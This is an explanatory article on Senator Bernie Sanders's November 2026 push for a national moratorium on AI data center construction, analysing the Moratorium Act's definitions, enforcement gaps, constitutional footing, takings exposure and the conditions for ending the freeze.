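# Bernie Sanders's call for a nationwide moratorium on data center construction

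## What Sanders and other members of Congress asked for in November 2026

In the days after the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a nationwide halt to the construction of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run online services and artificial intelligence (AI). He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, had already announced a bill to do this in March 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (the Moratorium Act). Sanders is an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, so they would soon control the agenda in each.

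Sanders made the call in at least two posts on X. Lee Yun-gu (2026), in Newsway's *데이터센터 멈춰라* ("Stop the data centers"), a Korean report that draws on CNBC and TechCrunch, dates the first to 5 November and describes it as a call to suspend data center construction across the country. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) links to what is probably the same post. Its ID number, which on X encodes the time of posting, dates it to the evening of 4 November in Washington. A blunter post followed on 7 November, also dated by its ID number. According to Newsweek, Sanders wrote that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium and that there are "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver."

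The claim about the majority goes slightly beyond the polling usually cited for it. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose the construction of AI data centers in their own area, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, but someone who gives that answer may still accept data centers elsewhere. Voters also went against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026), but none of those votes was on a national halt.

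### Data centers, megawatts and moratoriums

A data center houses racks of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. When someone checks a bank balance on a phone, streams a film or asks a chatbot a question, most of the work happens in a data center, possibly several states away. It also contains network equipment that connects the computers, cooling systems that often use water, and usually backup generators in case the grid fails. A small data center may take up one floor of an office block. The largest, called hyperscale data centers, cover whole campuses and mostly serve a handful of big technology companies.

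AI developers use data centers to train models and to answer users. In training, a developer runs a model over enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. A large training run occupies thousands of specialized chips at once for weeks or months. Answering users also takes computing power, which the field calls "compute", and the amount needed grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks they assign. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. That is the main reason developers keep building data centers, and it is also why a politician who wants to slow AI might try to restrict their construction.

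The industry describes a data center's size more often by the electricity it can draw at one moment, measured in megawatts, than by floor area. A megawatt is a million watts. An average American home uses a little over 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt running day and night matches roughly 800 homes. A 100-megawatt site matches about 80,000, a fair-sized city. These comparisons use average demand; a house with air conditioning may draw several times its average on a hot evening, whereas a data center's draw varies much less over the day. *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, a campaign page from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, estimates that AI in the United States could come to use as much electricity as 28 million households, or about 34,000 megawatts at 1.2 kilowatts each. The page doesn't show how the figure was derived, and the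 group is asking readers to support the bill, so the estimate is best read as an indication of size.

A moratorium is a legal halt to an activity, meant to end on a set date or once a condition is met. Newsweek defines a data center moratorium as a halt that may cover construction, approval or expansion. Most of the proposals in state legislatures in early 2026 had a fixed length, from a few months to several years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. The Moratorium Act would instead freeze new construction until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Existing data centers would keep running.

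### How the call reached Congress

The idea of a national halt came from outside Congress, from people concerned mainly with water and power. Food & Water Watch called for one in October 2025. Mitch Jones, who directs the group's policy and litigation work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the idea was mostly dismissed "out of hand". In December the group led a letter to Congress signed by about 230 organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. According to E&E News' *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*, the signatories were generally the most progressive environmental groups, and the more center-left organizations did not sign. Jones said that groups with ties to the communities fighting particular projects were the readiest to sign because they preferred one national campaign to a long series of state and local ones.

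The letter asked for a "National Data Center Moratorium Now!", a slogan that predates the November 2026 posts by almost a year. *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* (Portuondo 2026) reports that only Sanders appeared to act on the groups' request. On 16 December 2025 he endorsed a national moratorium in a video on social media. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson 2025). But he gave different reasons from the environmental groups. He spoke about employment and children's development, and did not mention the climate effects of data centers (Davidson 2025).

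From the start, some supporters of a moratorium have objected to what data centers do to the places around them, while others have objected to the AI the centers run. Sanders has tried to speak for both groups, and has been fairly open about which concern matters more to him. When Denver's mayor announced a moratorium for the city in February 2026, Sanders welcomed it in a statement from his office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. He wrote that local officials were right about land, water and electricity costs, but that these were "not the only reasons" for a halt, and he went on to discuss jobs and the loss of human control over AI. He also said that people had thought the proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months earlier.

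By 10 March a handful of House progressives had joined Sanders, including Maxwell Frost of Florida, who told Portuondo that wanting a pause "doesn't mean we're anti-innovation." On 25 March Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the Moratorium Act. The Senate version is S. 4214. Ocasio-Cortez planned at the time to introduce the House version, now H.R. 9442, within weeks. Both bills were before Congress by August, when Sanders discussed them with David Remnick in The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*.

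Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was the most senior new supporter of a moratorium that summer. He called for a national moratorium on AI data centers on 24 June at a meeting of the committee's energy subcommittee, in a statement published by House Energy and Commerce Democrats. He gave the same reasons as the environmental letter: diesel generators, water use that nobody had analyzed before approving a project, constant noise, light at night, and new chemicals that the Environmental Protection Agency was trying to approve quickly for use in data centers. Pallone wanted the moratorium to last until there was a way to ensure that data centers did no such harm, whereas the bill's title clause ties the end of its moratorium to the dangers of artificial intelligence.

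### The press conference of 17 November

Two weeks after the election, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol, where advocates joined current and newly elected House Democrats in urging Congress to pass the Moratorium Act. The fullest account is *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), a States Newsroom story that the Times Republican, an Iowa paper, carried.

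Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor of the House bill, told Americans "from across the political spectrum" that it was time to demand a nationwide moratorium. He said the alarm bells were flashing and that President Donald Trump and the White House were "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI." McGovern was a more useful ally than most because he is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills come to the floor.

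Chellie Pingree of Maine focused almost entirely on local effects, saying that data centers were driving up costs, straining the grid, polluting air and water and making people's lives worse, and that Americans did not want them when energy prices were already so high in places like Maine. In the new Congress, Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. Two newly elected Democrats who would take office in January, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium on new AI data centers, according to the Times Republican.

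Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also called for a moratorium on data centers in the week after the election. It was one of several measures he urged Republican colleagues to pass in the six weeks or so before they lost their majority. Newsweek presents his appeal as a reaction to heavy Republican losses, though one consistent with his earlier positions. In February he had cosponsored a bill that would make data centers supply their own power so that households did not pay for it. The November appeal does not by itself show that Hawley supports the Moratorium Act, since he could want a moratorium to protect households from those costs without wanting the conditions that Sanders would attach to lifting one.

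### A construction halt, a pause on AI and a ban on superintelligence

Members of Congress made several other demands in the same weeks, and news reports sometimes confused them. Congress could grant any one of these demands without the others.

A construction halt would stop new data centers from being built, but companies could still train more powerful models in the ones they have. A pause on advanced AI development would stop the training of certain models in any data center, but would not by itself prevent anyone from building a new data center to stream video. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would forbid systems that do not yet exist and would not affect most current AI work unless the definition were broad.

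On 4 November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wrote on X that the Democrats' top priorities for "day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of an "out of control" industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Ansari had won her first House term in November 2024 and taken office in January 2025. Her post does not mention data centers or ask for a halt to construction, and it leaves unclear whether she also supports the Moratorium Act. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reproduces the post and then discusses the ballot measures on data centers. It cautions that the backlash against data centers has to do with utility bills, noise and other effects of sites that use a lot of power, and not just with AI in general.

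Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wanted investigations. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

Sanders wants the construction halt, the pause and the ban, and has pursued them through more than one bill. On 23 September 2026, six months after the Moratorium Act, he unveiled separate legislation that would ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. That bill also lay behind his next large public step after the November posts, a speech on the Senate floor in which he called AI a national emergency. The speech took place on Wednesday 2 December. (Giella has it on the Tuesday, but Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate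 floor*, was still announcing it as a coming event on Wednesday morning.)

Sanders called AI a national emergency as a figure of speech. Only a president can declare one with legal effect, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Gioino expects Sanders to try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. Giella reports that Sanders asked his colleagues for legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The pause would last until new safeguards were in place, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Sanders mentioned data centers mainly as evidence, citing the votes against them as "an unmistakable message" that Congress should stand up to the technology companies. He seems to read too much into those votes, since a resident who voted against a data center because of its noise has not expressed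 a view on superintelligence.

Sanders shares responsibility with reporters for the confusion, because he treats the construction halt as a way of getting the pause. In March, his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presented the act as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was targeting data centers to slow the technology down and so give Congress time to debate the rules. On this view, data centers are easier to restrict than AI itself. Pallone and Pingree, judging by their statements, want the halt because of the data centers themselves.

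### The reasons Sanders gives

Jobs come first in most of Sanders's statements. In February he predicted that AI would eliminate tens of millions of blue-collar and white-collar jobs, across every sector of the American economy. The March announcement described a global race to be the first country to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some people expect the change to affect more people, and faster, than the Industrial Revolution did, but that Congress had "done virtually nothing".

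The next concern is who gains from AI. Sanders objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide how the economy will change, using the same phrase in both his February and March statements. The announcement of the bill calls for three safeguards, one of which is that AI's economic gains should go to workers and not only to the owners of technology companies.

Sanders also raised the safety of AI itself. In February he said that a number of very knowledgeable experts fear AI could soon become smarter than humans and escape their control. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the draft text of the bill, opens with warnings from experts and industry leaders about the catastrophic consequences of unchecked AI. The March announcement quotes several of these people. In 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives,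 including Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said something similar about slowing down. The remarks quoted in the announcement all concern the development of AI rather than data center construction, and those by Hassabis and Amodei depend on other countries doing the same. The bill addresses that condition by banning exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

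By December, the danger to humanity had become central to Sanders's argument. He said in the Senate speech that the experts' fears might be misplaced and AI might develop safely, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry."

Electricity prices, water and the environment are also among Sanders's concerns, but he added them later and spends less time on them. Davidson heard little or nothing about them in the December 2025 video. In February, Sanders called the environmental concerns "very real." The third safeguard in the bill's March announcement was that AI must not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. Ocasio-Cortez gives the local effects more prominence. In the same announcement, she listed rising electric bills alongside immigration authorities' use of AI to surveil Americans and the spread of sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and blamed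 all three on the absence of federal law.

Sanders's underlying argument is about democracy. He says that Congress is far behind in understanding AI, that a few companies are meanwhile making decisions that affect everyone, and that a halt would, in the words of the 2025 video, "give democracy a chance to catch up". He told Remnick in August that conservatives, moderates and progressives were all asking the same questions about the data centers going up near them: whether their children would have jobs, whether they would have any privacy left, and why they should help large corporations that do not care about them.

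## Which buildings and what work the bill would freeze

Sanders asked in his posts for a moratorium on data centers in general, and the official title of his bill refers to "the construction of new data centers". The bill's operative clauses, however, apply only to AI data centers, and they would stop upgrades to existing ones as well as new construction. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June 2026, three months after Sanders's office put forward the Senate text. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's note to its clients, calls the two bills identical.

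### The definition of an AI data center

A 2007 federal energy law broadly defines a data center as any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, according to *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. More than 5,000 data centers reportedly operate in the United States, and many of them do ordinary computing for hospitals, banks and government offices. A moratorium that used the 2007 definition would affect all of them.

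The Moratorium Act has its own definition, in section 3(a). A set of buildings and equipment is an AI data center if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It stands on one site, or on sites that are contiguous, adjacent or otherwise connected.
2. One company, or several companies under common control, own or operate it.
3. It passes either an AI-use test or a hardware test. It passes the AI-use test if its operators use it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It passes the hardware test if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts (MW) and it also has either dense racks (it can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack) or direct liquid cooling (it pipes liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware).

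A rack is a cabinet, roughly the size of a tall refrigerator, that holds a stack of computers.

The conditions about location and ownership exclude almost nothing, since any single building with a single owner meets them, but they matter for deciding how much counts as one data center. Three 8 MW buildings on neighboring lots, each held by a different subsidiary of the same parent, count as one 24 MW data center, so a developer could not avoid the 20 MW threshold by dividing a campus among subsidiaries. The phrase "otherwise connected" is vague. AI developers sometimes link distant sites by fiber-optic cable to train one model, and the bill does not specify whether a cable is a connection. Courts usually interpret a general phrase in light of the specific words beside it, here "contiguous" and "adjacent", so a cable several hundred miles long would probably not be enough.

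The AI-use test has no minimum size, and the hardware test does not mention AI. Four invented sites show how much follows from that.

| Invented site | Runs AI at scale? | Over 20 MW? | Dense racks or direct liquid cooling? | AI data center? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MW site that serves a large AI model | Probably | No | Irrelevant at this size | Probably yes |
| 30 MW air-cooled cloud site with 10-kilowatt racks | Depends on its customers | Yes | No | No, unless customers run AI at scale |
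| 25 MW liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer that runs no AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing 100 MW AI site that is getting new chips | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |

The 12 MW site could hold roughly 80 modern AI racks, with nearly 6,000 chips in total. It is too small to meet the hardware test, so whether the bill covers it depends on the phrase "at scale", which the bill does not define. A court would probably find that the site operates at scale, since that many chips could serve a great many users.

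A supercomputer that only simulates weather or nuclear reactions would still be an "artificial intelligence data center" under the bill, which has no exemption for universities, national laboratories or the military. Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is liquid-cooled and has drawn more than 20 MW. Defining the buildings by power and cooling is practical because an inspector can read a power rating and see cooling pipes, but can't easily tell what software is running. The drafters seem to have accepted some overreach in exchange for a test that is hard to evade.

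The cloud site narrowly avoids the freeze. The hardware test depends on how much power a site is "designed or equipped" to deliver to "a single server rack". If the racks draw 10 kilowatts each but the wiring could supply 20 to even one of them, the whole 30 MW site meets that test. The site could also be covered under the AI-use test if a large enough tenant runs AI on the computers it rents there.

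The bill's 20-kilowatt threshold separates AI racks from ordinary ones quite well. Racks for websites, email and business records typically draw 5 to 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips that came into wide use in 2025, draws about 120 kilowatts, and newer designs tend to draw more. Even the previous generation can reach the threshold, since one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw a little over 10 kilowatts and a cabinet can hold two of them. The racks it misclassifies will mostly be dense ones that do other work. *Section by Section* (2026), a five-page summary of the bill, replaces the figure with the phrase "high-performance server racks", so its readers could not work this out.

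### Construction, upgrades and work already under way

Under the bill, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the day it becomes law until Congress has passed the laws the bill lists and expressly ended the moratorium. This would stop work already under way as well as new projects.

The bill would stop developers who have every permit in hand and those whose buildings are nine-tenths finished. It has no grace period and no exemptions, even for signed contracts or for closing up a half-finished roof before winter, although a court would surely permit work that kept a site safe. Many laws that restrict building let projects above a certain stage continue. The omission may be deliberate, given that Sanders wants to slow AI and many of the largest sites are already under construction.

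The bill may have a loophole because its definition uses the present tense, covering facilities that "are used" for AI. A 12 MW building that is still a steel frame is not used for anything, and it is too small to meet the hardware test, so a literal reading would let its owner finish it. A judge would probably reject that reading, because it would make the word "new" meaningless for smaller sites, and would look at the building's intended use instead. A developer might then avoid stating an intended use, put up a plain shell, and choose tenants later.

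The Moratorium Act sets no numerical threshold for "at scale", whether in chips, users or calculations. By contrast, California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, applies to those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and New York's freeze starts at 50 MW. OpenAI and Google clearly operate at scale, but without a figure it is hard to say whether a hospital network does when it runs a model on every X-ray it takes. The act also doesn't assign any agency to define the term by regulation, so companies would have to guess what it means until somebody sued.

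"Upgrading" matters more, because it determines what happens inside data centers that already exist. If the owner of the 100 MW site replaced its chips with newer ones that do twice as much work for the same electricity, the site's AI capacity would double without any added floor space. The bill counts "server racks" as part of the data center, so swapping old racks for better ones changes the data center itself, and most people would call that an upgrade. Replacing a burnt-out chip with an identical one looks more like a repair. Software improvements, extra memory and better pumps fall between those cases.

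The owner could also argue from the bill's title and the heading of section 3, which mention only new data centers. Judges do consult headings when a word is ambiguous. *Section by Section* gives the owner some support too, because it describes a moratorium on "all new AI data center projects", where the bill itself says "new or existing". The difference matters because operators replace AI chips every few years. Under the bill's wording, the equipment in existing sites would gradually become outdated, while under the summary's wording, companies could keep modernizing everything they had already built.

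The 30 MW cloud site is not an AI data center, so work on it does not count as constructing or upgrading one, at least until the owner installs AI racks. The bill also leaves unclear whether installing them would count as constructing a new AI data center.

### Reports, inspections and the missing penalty

The Secretary of Energy would send Congress a report every quarter and publish it on the department's website. For each AI data center, it would have to cover:

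- water use, energy use and infrastructure needs;
- greenhouse gas emissions on and off the site, with air quality readings from the fence line;
- wastewater, waste heat, cooling chemicals and noise;
- wages, benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs;
- the financial vehicles behind the site, and any agreements about land or utilities or with government bodies;
- a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidy.

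Residents near a proposed site often have little information beyond the developer's promises, so this list could be useful even if the freeze never took effect. Congress could also pass it separately. But the subsidy item is badly drafted. More than thirty states offer tax breaks to data centers, so nobody could truthfully sign the certification for many existing sites, and the bill has no provision for that case.

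The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires a federal agency to complete an approval process lasting months before it gathers information on data centers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Moratorium Act does not waive this process, so the first quarterly report would probably be late. In a pilot study, the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical arm, surveyed 50 data centers about their energy use and got 9 replies (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

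The bill does address the silence of the other 41. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites, and make "future permitting" conditional on compliance. The first three are ordinary investigative powers and would probably be enough to establish who was still building. The power over permits is limited because developers get most of their approvals from towns, counties and states, and the Energy Department does not issue building permits. Congress could not order local officials to refuse them either, because the Constitution forbids it to command state officials in this way, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report of 3 September 2026. That leaves federal permits, such as those for filling wetlands, which other agencies issue and many projects don't need. The permit condition would not affect a company that already had all its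 permits.

The bill sets no fine or criminal penalty for building during the moratorium, and it gives neighbors no right to sue. The Justice Department could ask a federal court to order a company to stop, and courts have sometimes granted such orders when a statute did not mention them. A company that disobeyed the order would be in contempt of court. Large developers would probably comply without a court order, since banks and insurers do not like to back plainly illegal construction. But a smaller company that disputed whether the bill covered its work, such as one replacing chips and calling it maintenance, would risk little by continuing until a judge ordered it to stop. If Congress seriously considered the bill, daily fines would be an obvious addition.

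### Whether Congress has the power to stop construction

Every law Congress passes must rest on a power that the Constitution lists. Those powers include no general authority over buildings, so the bill would rest on the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has divided this power into three parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce* (2021). Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and telecommunication networks; protect the vehicles, people and goods that move through them; and regulate local economic activity that, added up across the country, substantially affects interstate commerce.

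Congress's power over interstate commerce extends to much local activity. In 1942 the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for his own farm, and in 2005 it let Congress forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own use. The Court set a limit in 1995, when it struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools because merely possessing a gun is not an economic activity. Building a data center that costs billions of dollars and serves customers in every state is clearly an economic activity. In a closer precedent, home builders challenged the Endangered Species Act's protection of an animal that lives in a single state. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law, with one judge reasoning that commercial development is plainly interstate.

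The September report that Legis1 summarizes makes another argument for congressional authority. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as both a channel and an instrument of interstate commerce, and data centers perform vital functions in it, so Congress could regulate their design, siting and construction directly. No court has yet ruled on this argument. Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple*, likewise reports that analysts consider the extent of federal authority untested. The article's example is the division of authority between the states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which is a harder question than a plain ban on construction.

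The sponsors could strengthen their case by adding findings on how data centers affect interstate commerce. Courts give such findings some weight, though they do not require them. The Moratorium Act has sixteen findings, nearly all of them remarks by executives and scientists about the dangers of AI. Only one describes an actual data center, the Louisiana site that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is building, and none mentions interstate commerce. The sponsors could easily fix this by adding findings about electricity, which routinely crosses state lines. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) describe the costs and reliability problems that data centers may impose on other electricity users as a focus of legislation in this Congress.

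Opponents might do better to attack the bill's unclear wording than Congress's power to impose the moratorium. States have traditionally regulated land use, and in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) the Supreme Court required exceedingly clear language when Congress means to change the balance of power over private property. The phrase "may not commence or proceed" is clear, but a court could read the less clear terms "at scale" and "upgrading" narrowly. The halt would then still apply to large new sites but not to small sites or chip replacements.

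Developers would also claim unfair treatment, as they have begun to do against local moratoriums, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026). In August the developer DC Blox sued Nashville over a zoning moratorium that blocked a hyperscale site next to the city zoo, calling it a targeted attack that violated the company's rights to due process and equal protection. Lawyers at Vorys had advised in April that such arguments are stronger where a government singles out data centers without a sound factual basis. Against a federal law, a developer could argue that the bill treats two 30 MW sites differently because only one uses liquid cooling. That argument, though logical, would probably lose, because courts require only some rational basis when Congress regulates business and tolerate imprecise distinctions.

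### When a freeze becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. For a long time this applied only when the government seized or occupied property. Firestone's *Temporary Moratoria and Regulatory Takings Jurisprudence After Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council* describes how the Supreme Court extended it to regulation in 1922, when Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation that goes "too far" is a taking.

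The Court has since developed two main tests for whether the government must compensate an owner for a regulation. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government nearly always has to pay if a regulation removes all economic use of a piece of land. In most other cases, judges use the test from *Penn Central* (1978), in which the owners of Grand Central Terminal lost their claim against New York City for refusing to let them build an office tower on top of it. Judges weigh how much the owner has lost, how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and what kind of government action is involved. A physical invasion counts heavily for the owner, while a general program that spreads benefits and burdens across many people counts for the government. Lawyers find the results hard to predict because there is no formula for combining these factors.

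The leading case on moratoriums, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), arose at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. In 1981 a regional planning agency sharply limited building there to reduce the runoff that was clouding the lake, and then halted much of it while it wrote a new plan. Several hundred landowners sued, arguing that a total ban is a taking even when it is temporary. The litigation lasted 18 years, according to CP&DR, a California planning newsletter. Six of the nine justices rejected the landowners' argument, in an opinion by Justice Stevens. According to the extract in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), a rule requiring compensation for every total ban, however brief, would apply even to normal delays in getting a building permit. Temporary bans would therefore go through the *Penn Central* test, with the length of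 the delay as one factor among several. The federal government had supported the planning agency in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, by Olson, Cruden and colleagues.

The majority counted the halt as 32 months, while the dissenters counted nearly six years because they included a later period in which owners still could not build. Rehnquist (2002), in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, accepted that ordinary delays in planning decisions are not takings but thought this halt was nothing like them. Stevens allowed that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but he accepted 32 months because the trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed that long to write its plan.

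An owner whose half-built data center fell under the Moratorium Act could rely heavily on that. The Tahoe agency paused building while it wrote a plan, which it finished. Sanders's freeze has no end date and would continue until Congress had enacted a long list of laws. Congress often fails to pass far simpler ones, and if the freeze lasted long enough, a court might stop regarding it as temporary. The owner would also have unusually solid expectations, having obtained permits, drawn loans and put up steel after the Trump administration had been urging companies to build. In a North Carolina lawsuit described by WilmerHale, a developer says that it relied on a zoning permit and spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center before Chatham County adopted its moratorium. The developer is claiming vested rights under state law. A federal statute would override those rights, but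 the money the developer spent would still count under *Penn Central*.

The government would reply that the owner still has the land and the building, which could be finished as a warehouse or as an air-cooled data center with ordinary racks. That would probably defeat any claim under the 1992 rule. Courts applying *Penn Central* have also tended to rule against owners whose property keeps some value, and the 1978 opinion cited earlier cases in which owners got nothing after losing 75 percent or more of their property's value. The government also has a precedent for closing a whole industry. During the Second World War it ordered gold mines to shut so that their miners could do more essential work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation. But that order was a wartime measure and lasted less than three years. Congress would have to persuade judges that the dangers listed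 in the bill, most of them predictions, are comparable to those of wartime.

An owner of bare land would probably lose a takings claim, and so would almost anyone who sued in the first year. Losses on half-built projects would grow with every year of the freeze, and some of their owners would have a serious claim by the third or fourth. Claims of this size against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot suspend a law. Winning would therefore shift the loss from investors to taxpayers but would not restart construction.

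Congress could avoid most of these claims by exempting projects already under way. Maine's governor vetoed a state freeze because of one such project. But a large data center takes a year or more to build, and with this exemption much of the current building boom would be finished before the national halt had any effect.

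## What would end the freeze, and the linked ban on chip exports

A half-finished data center would stand idle until Congress enacted the laws on the bill's list and expressly ended the freeze. Those laws must "ensure" certain results for AI products, for the jobs and wealth those products affect, and for data centers built after the freeze.

No statute could meet some of these conditions if a court read "ensure" literally, because a law can require, forbid, fund or punish, but it can seldom guarantee a result. In practice, Congress would decide whether its own laws met the conditions, so each condition would be about as strict as the majority at the time wanted.

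### Federal approval of AI products before release

The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before companies released them, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten privacy, civil rights, the health and well-being of working families or the future of humanity. "Safe and effective" is the standard in American drug law, which requires a company to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually with clinical trials, that a medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A law that met the condition would give some agency similar power to test AI models and keep them off the market until it approved them.

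The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, while AI companies constantly release and revise products. The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence products", a term that arguably includes spam filters. Congress would almost certainly limit the review to the most capable models and declare the condition met.

Some bills would partly meet the conditions for ending the freeze. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would set up a framework for testing the most advanced AI models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Testing alone would not give the government the power to block a model. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to a license. Their bill would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal evaluation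 program. The two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems, but this would help only once a system is running. Sanders's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could review models before release if Congress created it.

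### Jobs and the wealth from AI

To make sure workers share in AI's gains, Congress would at a minimum have to adopt policies "to prevent job displacement" and see that the companies' wealth "is shared with the people of the United States".

Preventing displacement is probably the hardest item on the list, because displacement is difficult to identify. Ocasio-Cortez said at the bill's launch that AI had caused more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people every month for many reasons, and a company that blames AI may be covering for weak sales. A ban on AI layoffs would also miss companies that displace workers by not replacing those who leave.

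Congress could instead tax automation or shorten the working week so that more people share the remaining work. Sanders introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in 2024. The bills with support in both parties are much milder. One in the House would give employers a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year per employee for AI training, according to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*. That might help a bookkeeper learn new software, but it would not stop an employer from needing fewer bookkeepers. Still, the moratorium bill calls for policies "to prevent" displacement, and Congress could interpret that loosely enough to include training.

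Sharing the wealth is easier to legislate. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and Congress could fund a similar dividend by taxing AI companies or taking public stakes in them. The Moratorium Act names no amount, so even a small levy would technically meet the condition. The Senate AI bills that drew attention in September 2026 were about safety and control: a kill switch bill from John Kennedy, Sanders's ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Hawley. None had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

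### Conditions on data centers built afterwards

The remaining conditions apply only to AI data centers that companies build or upgrade after the freeze, so an existing site could keep raising its neighbors' bills without breaching any of those conditions.

Congress could copy a South Dakota law to meet several of the conditions for ending the freeze. Thompson and Richesin (2026), analysts at S&P Global Market Intelligence, describe S.B. 135, which the state passed on 30 March 2026. Data center operators there must pay the full cost of their electricity supply, and utilities may not raise household rates to cover it. The state may not grant data centers tax exemptions or stop local governments from restricting them.

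One condition for ending the freeze is that new AI data centers must not increase consumers' bills at all. South Dakota's approach deals with the cost of new wires and substations, but a large new customer can also push up the wholesale price that everyone pays for power. To prevent that, a law would probably have to require each data center to bring its own new power supply, as the bill Hawley cosponsored in February would. The House passed a bill in 2026 to shield households from these costs. Senate Democrats blocked it in September because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) calls the measure "relatively toothless".

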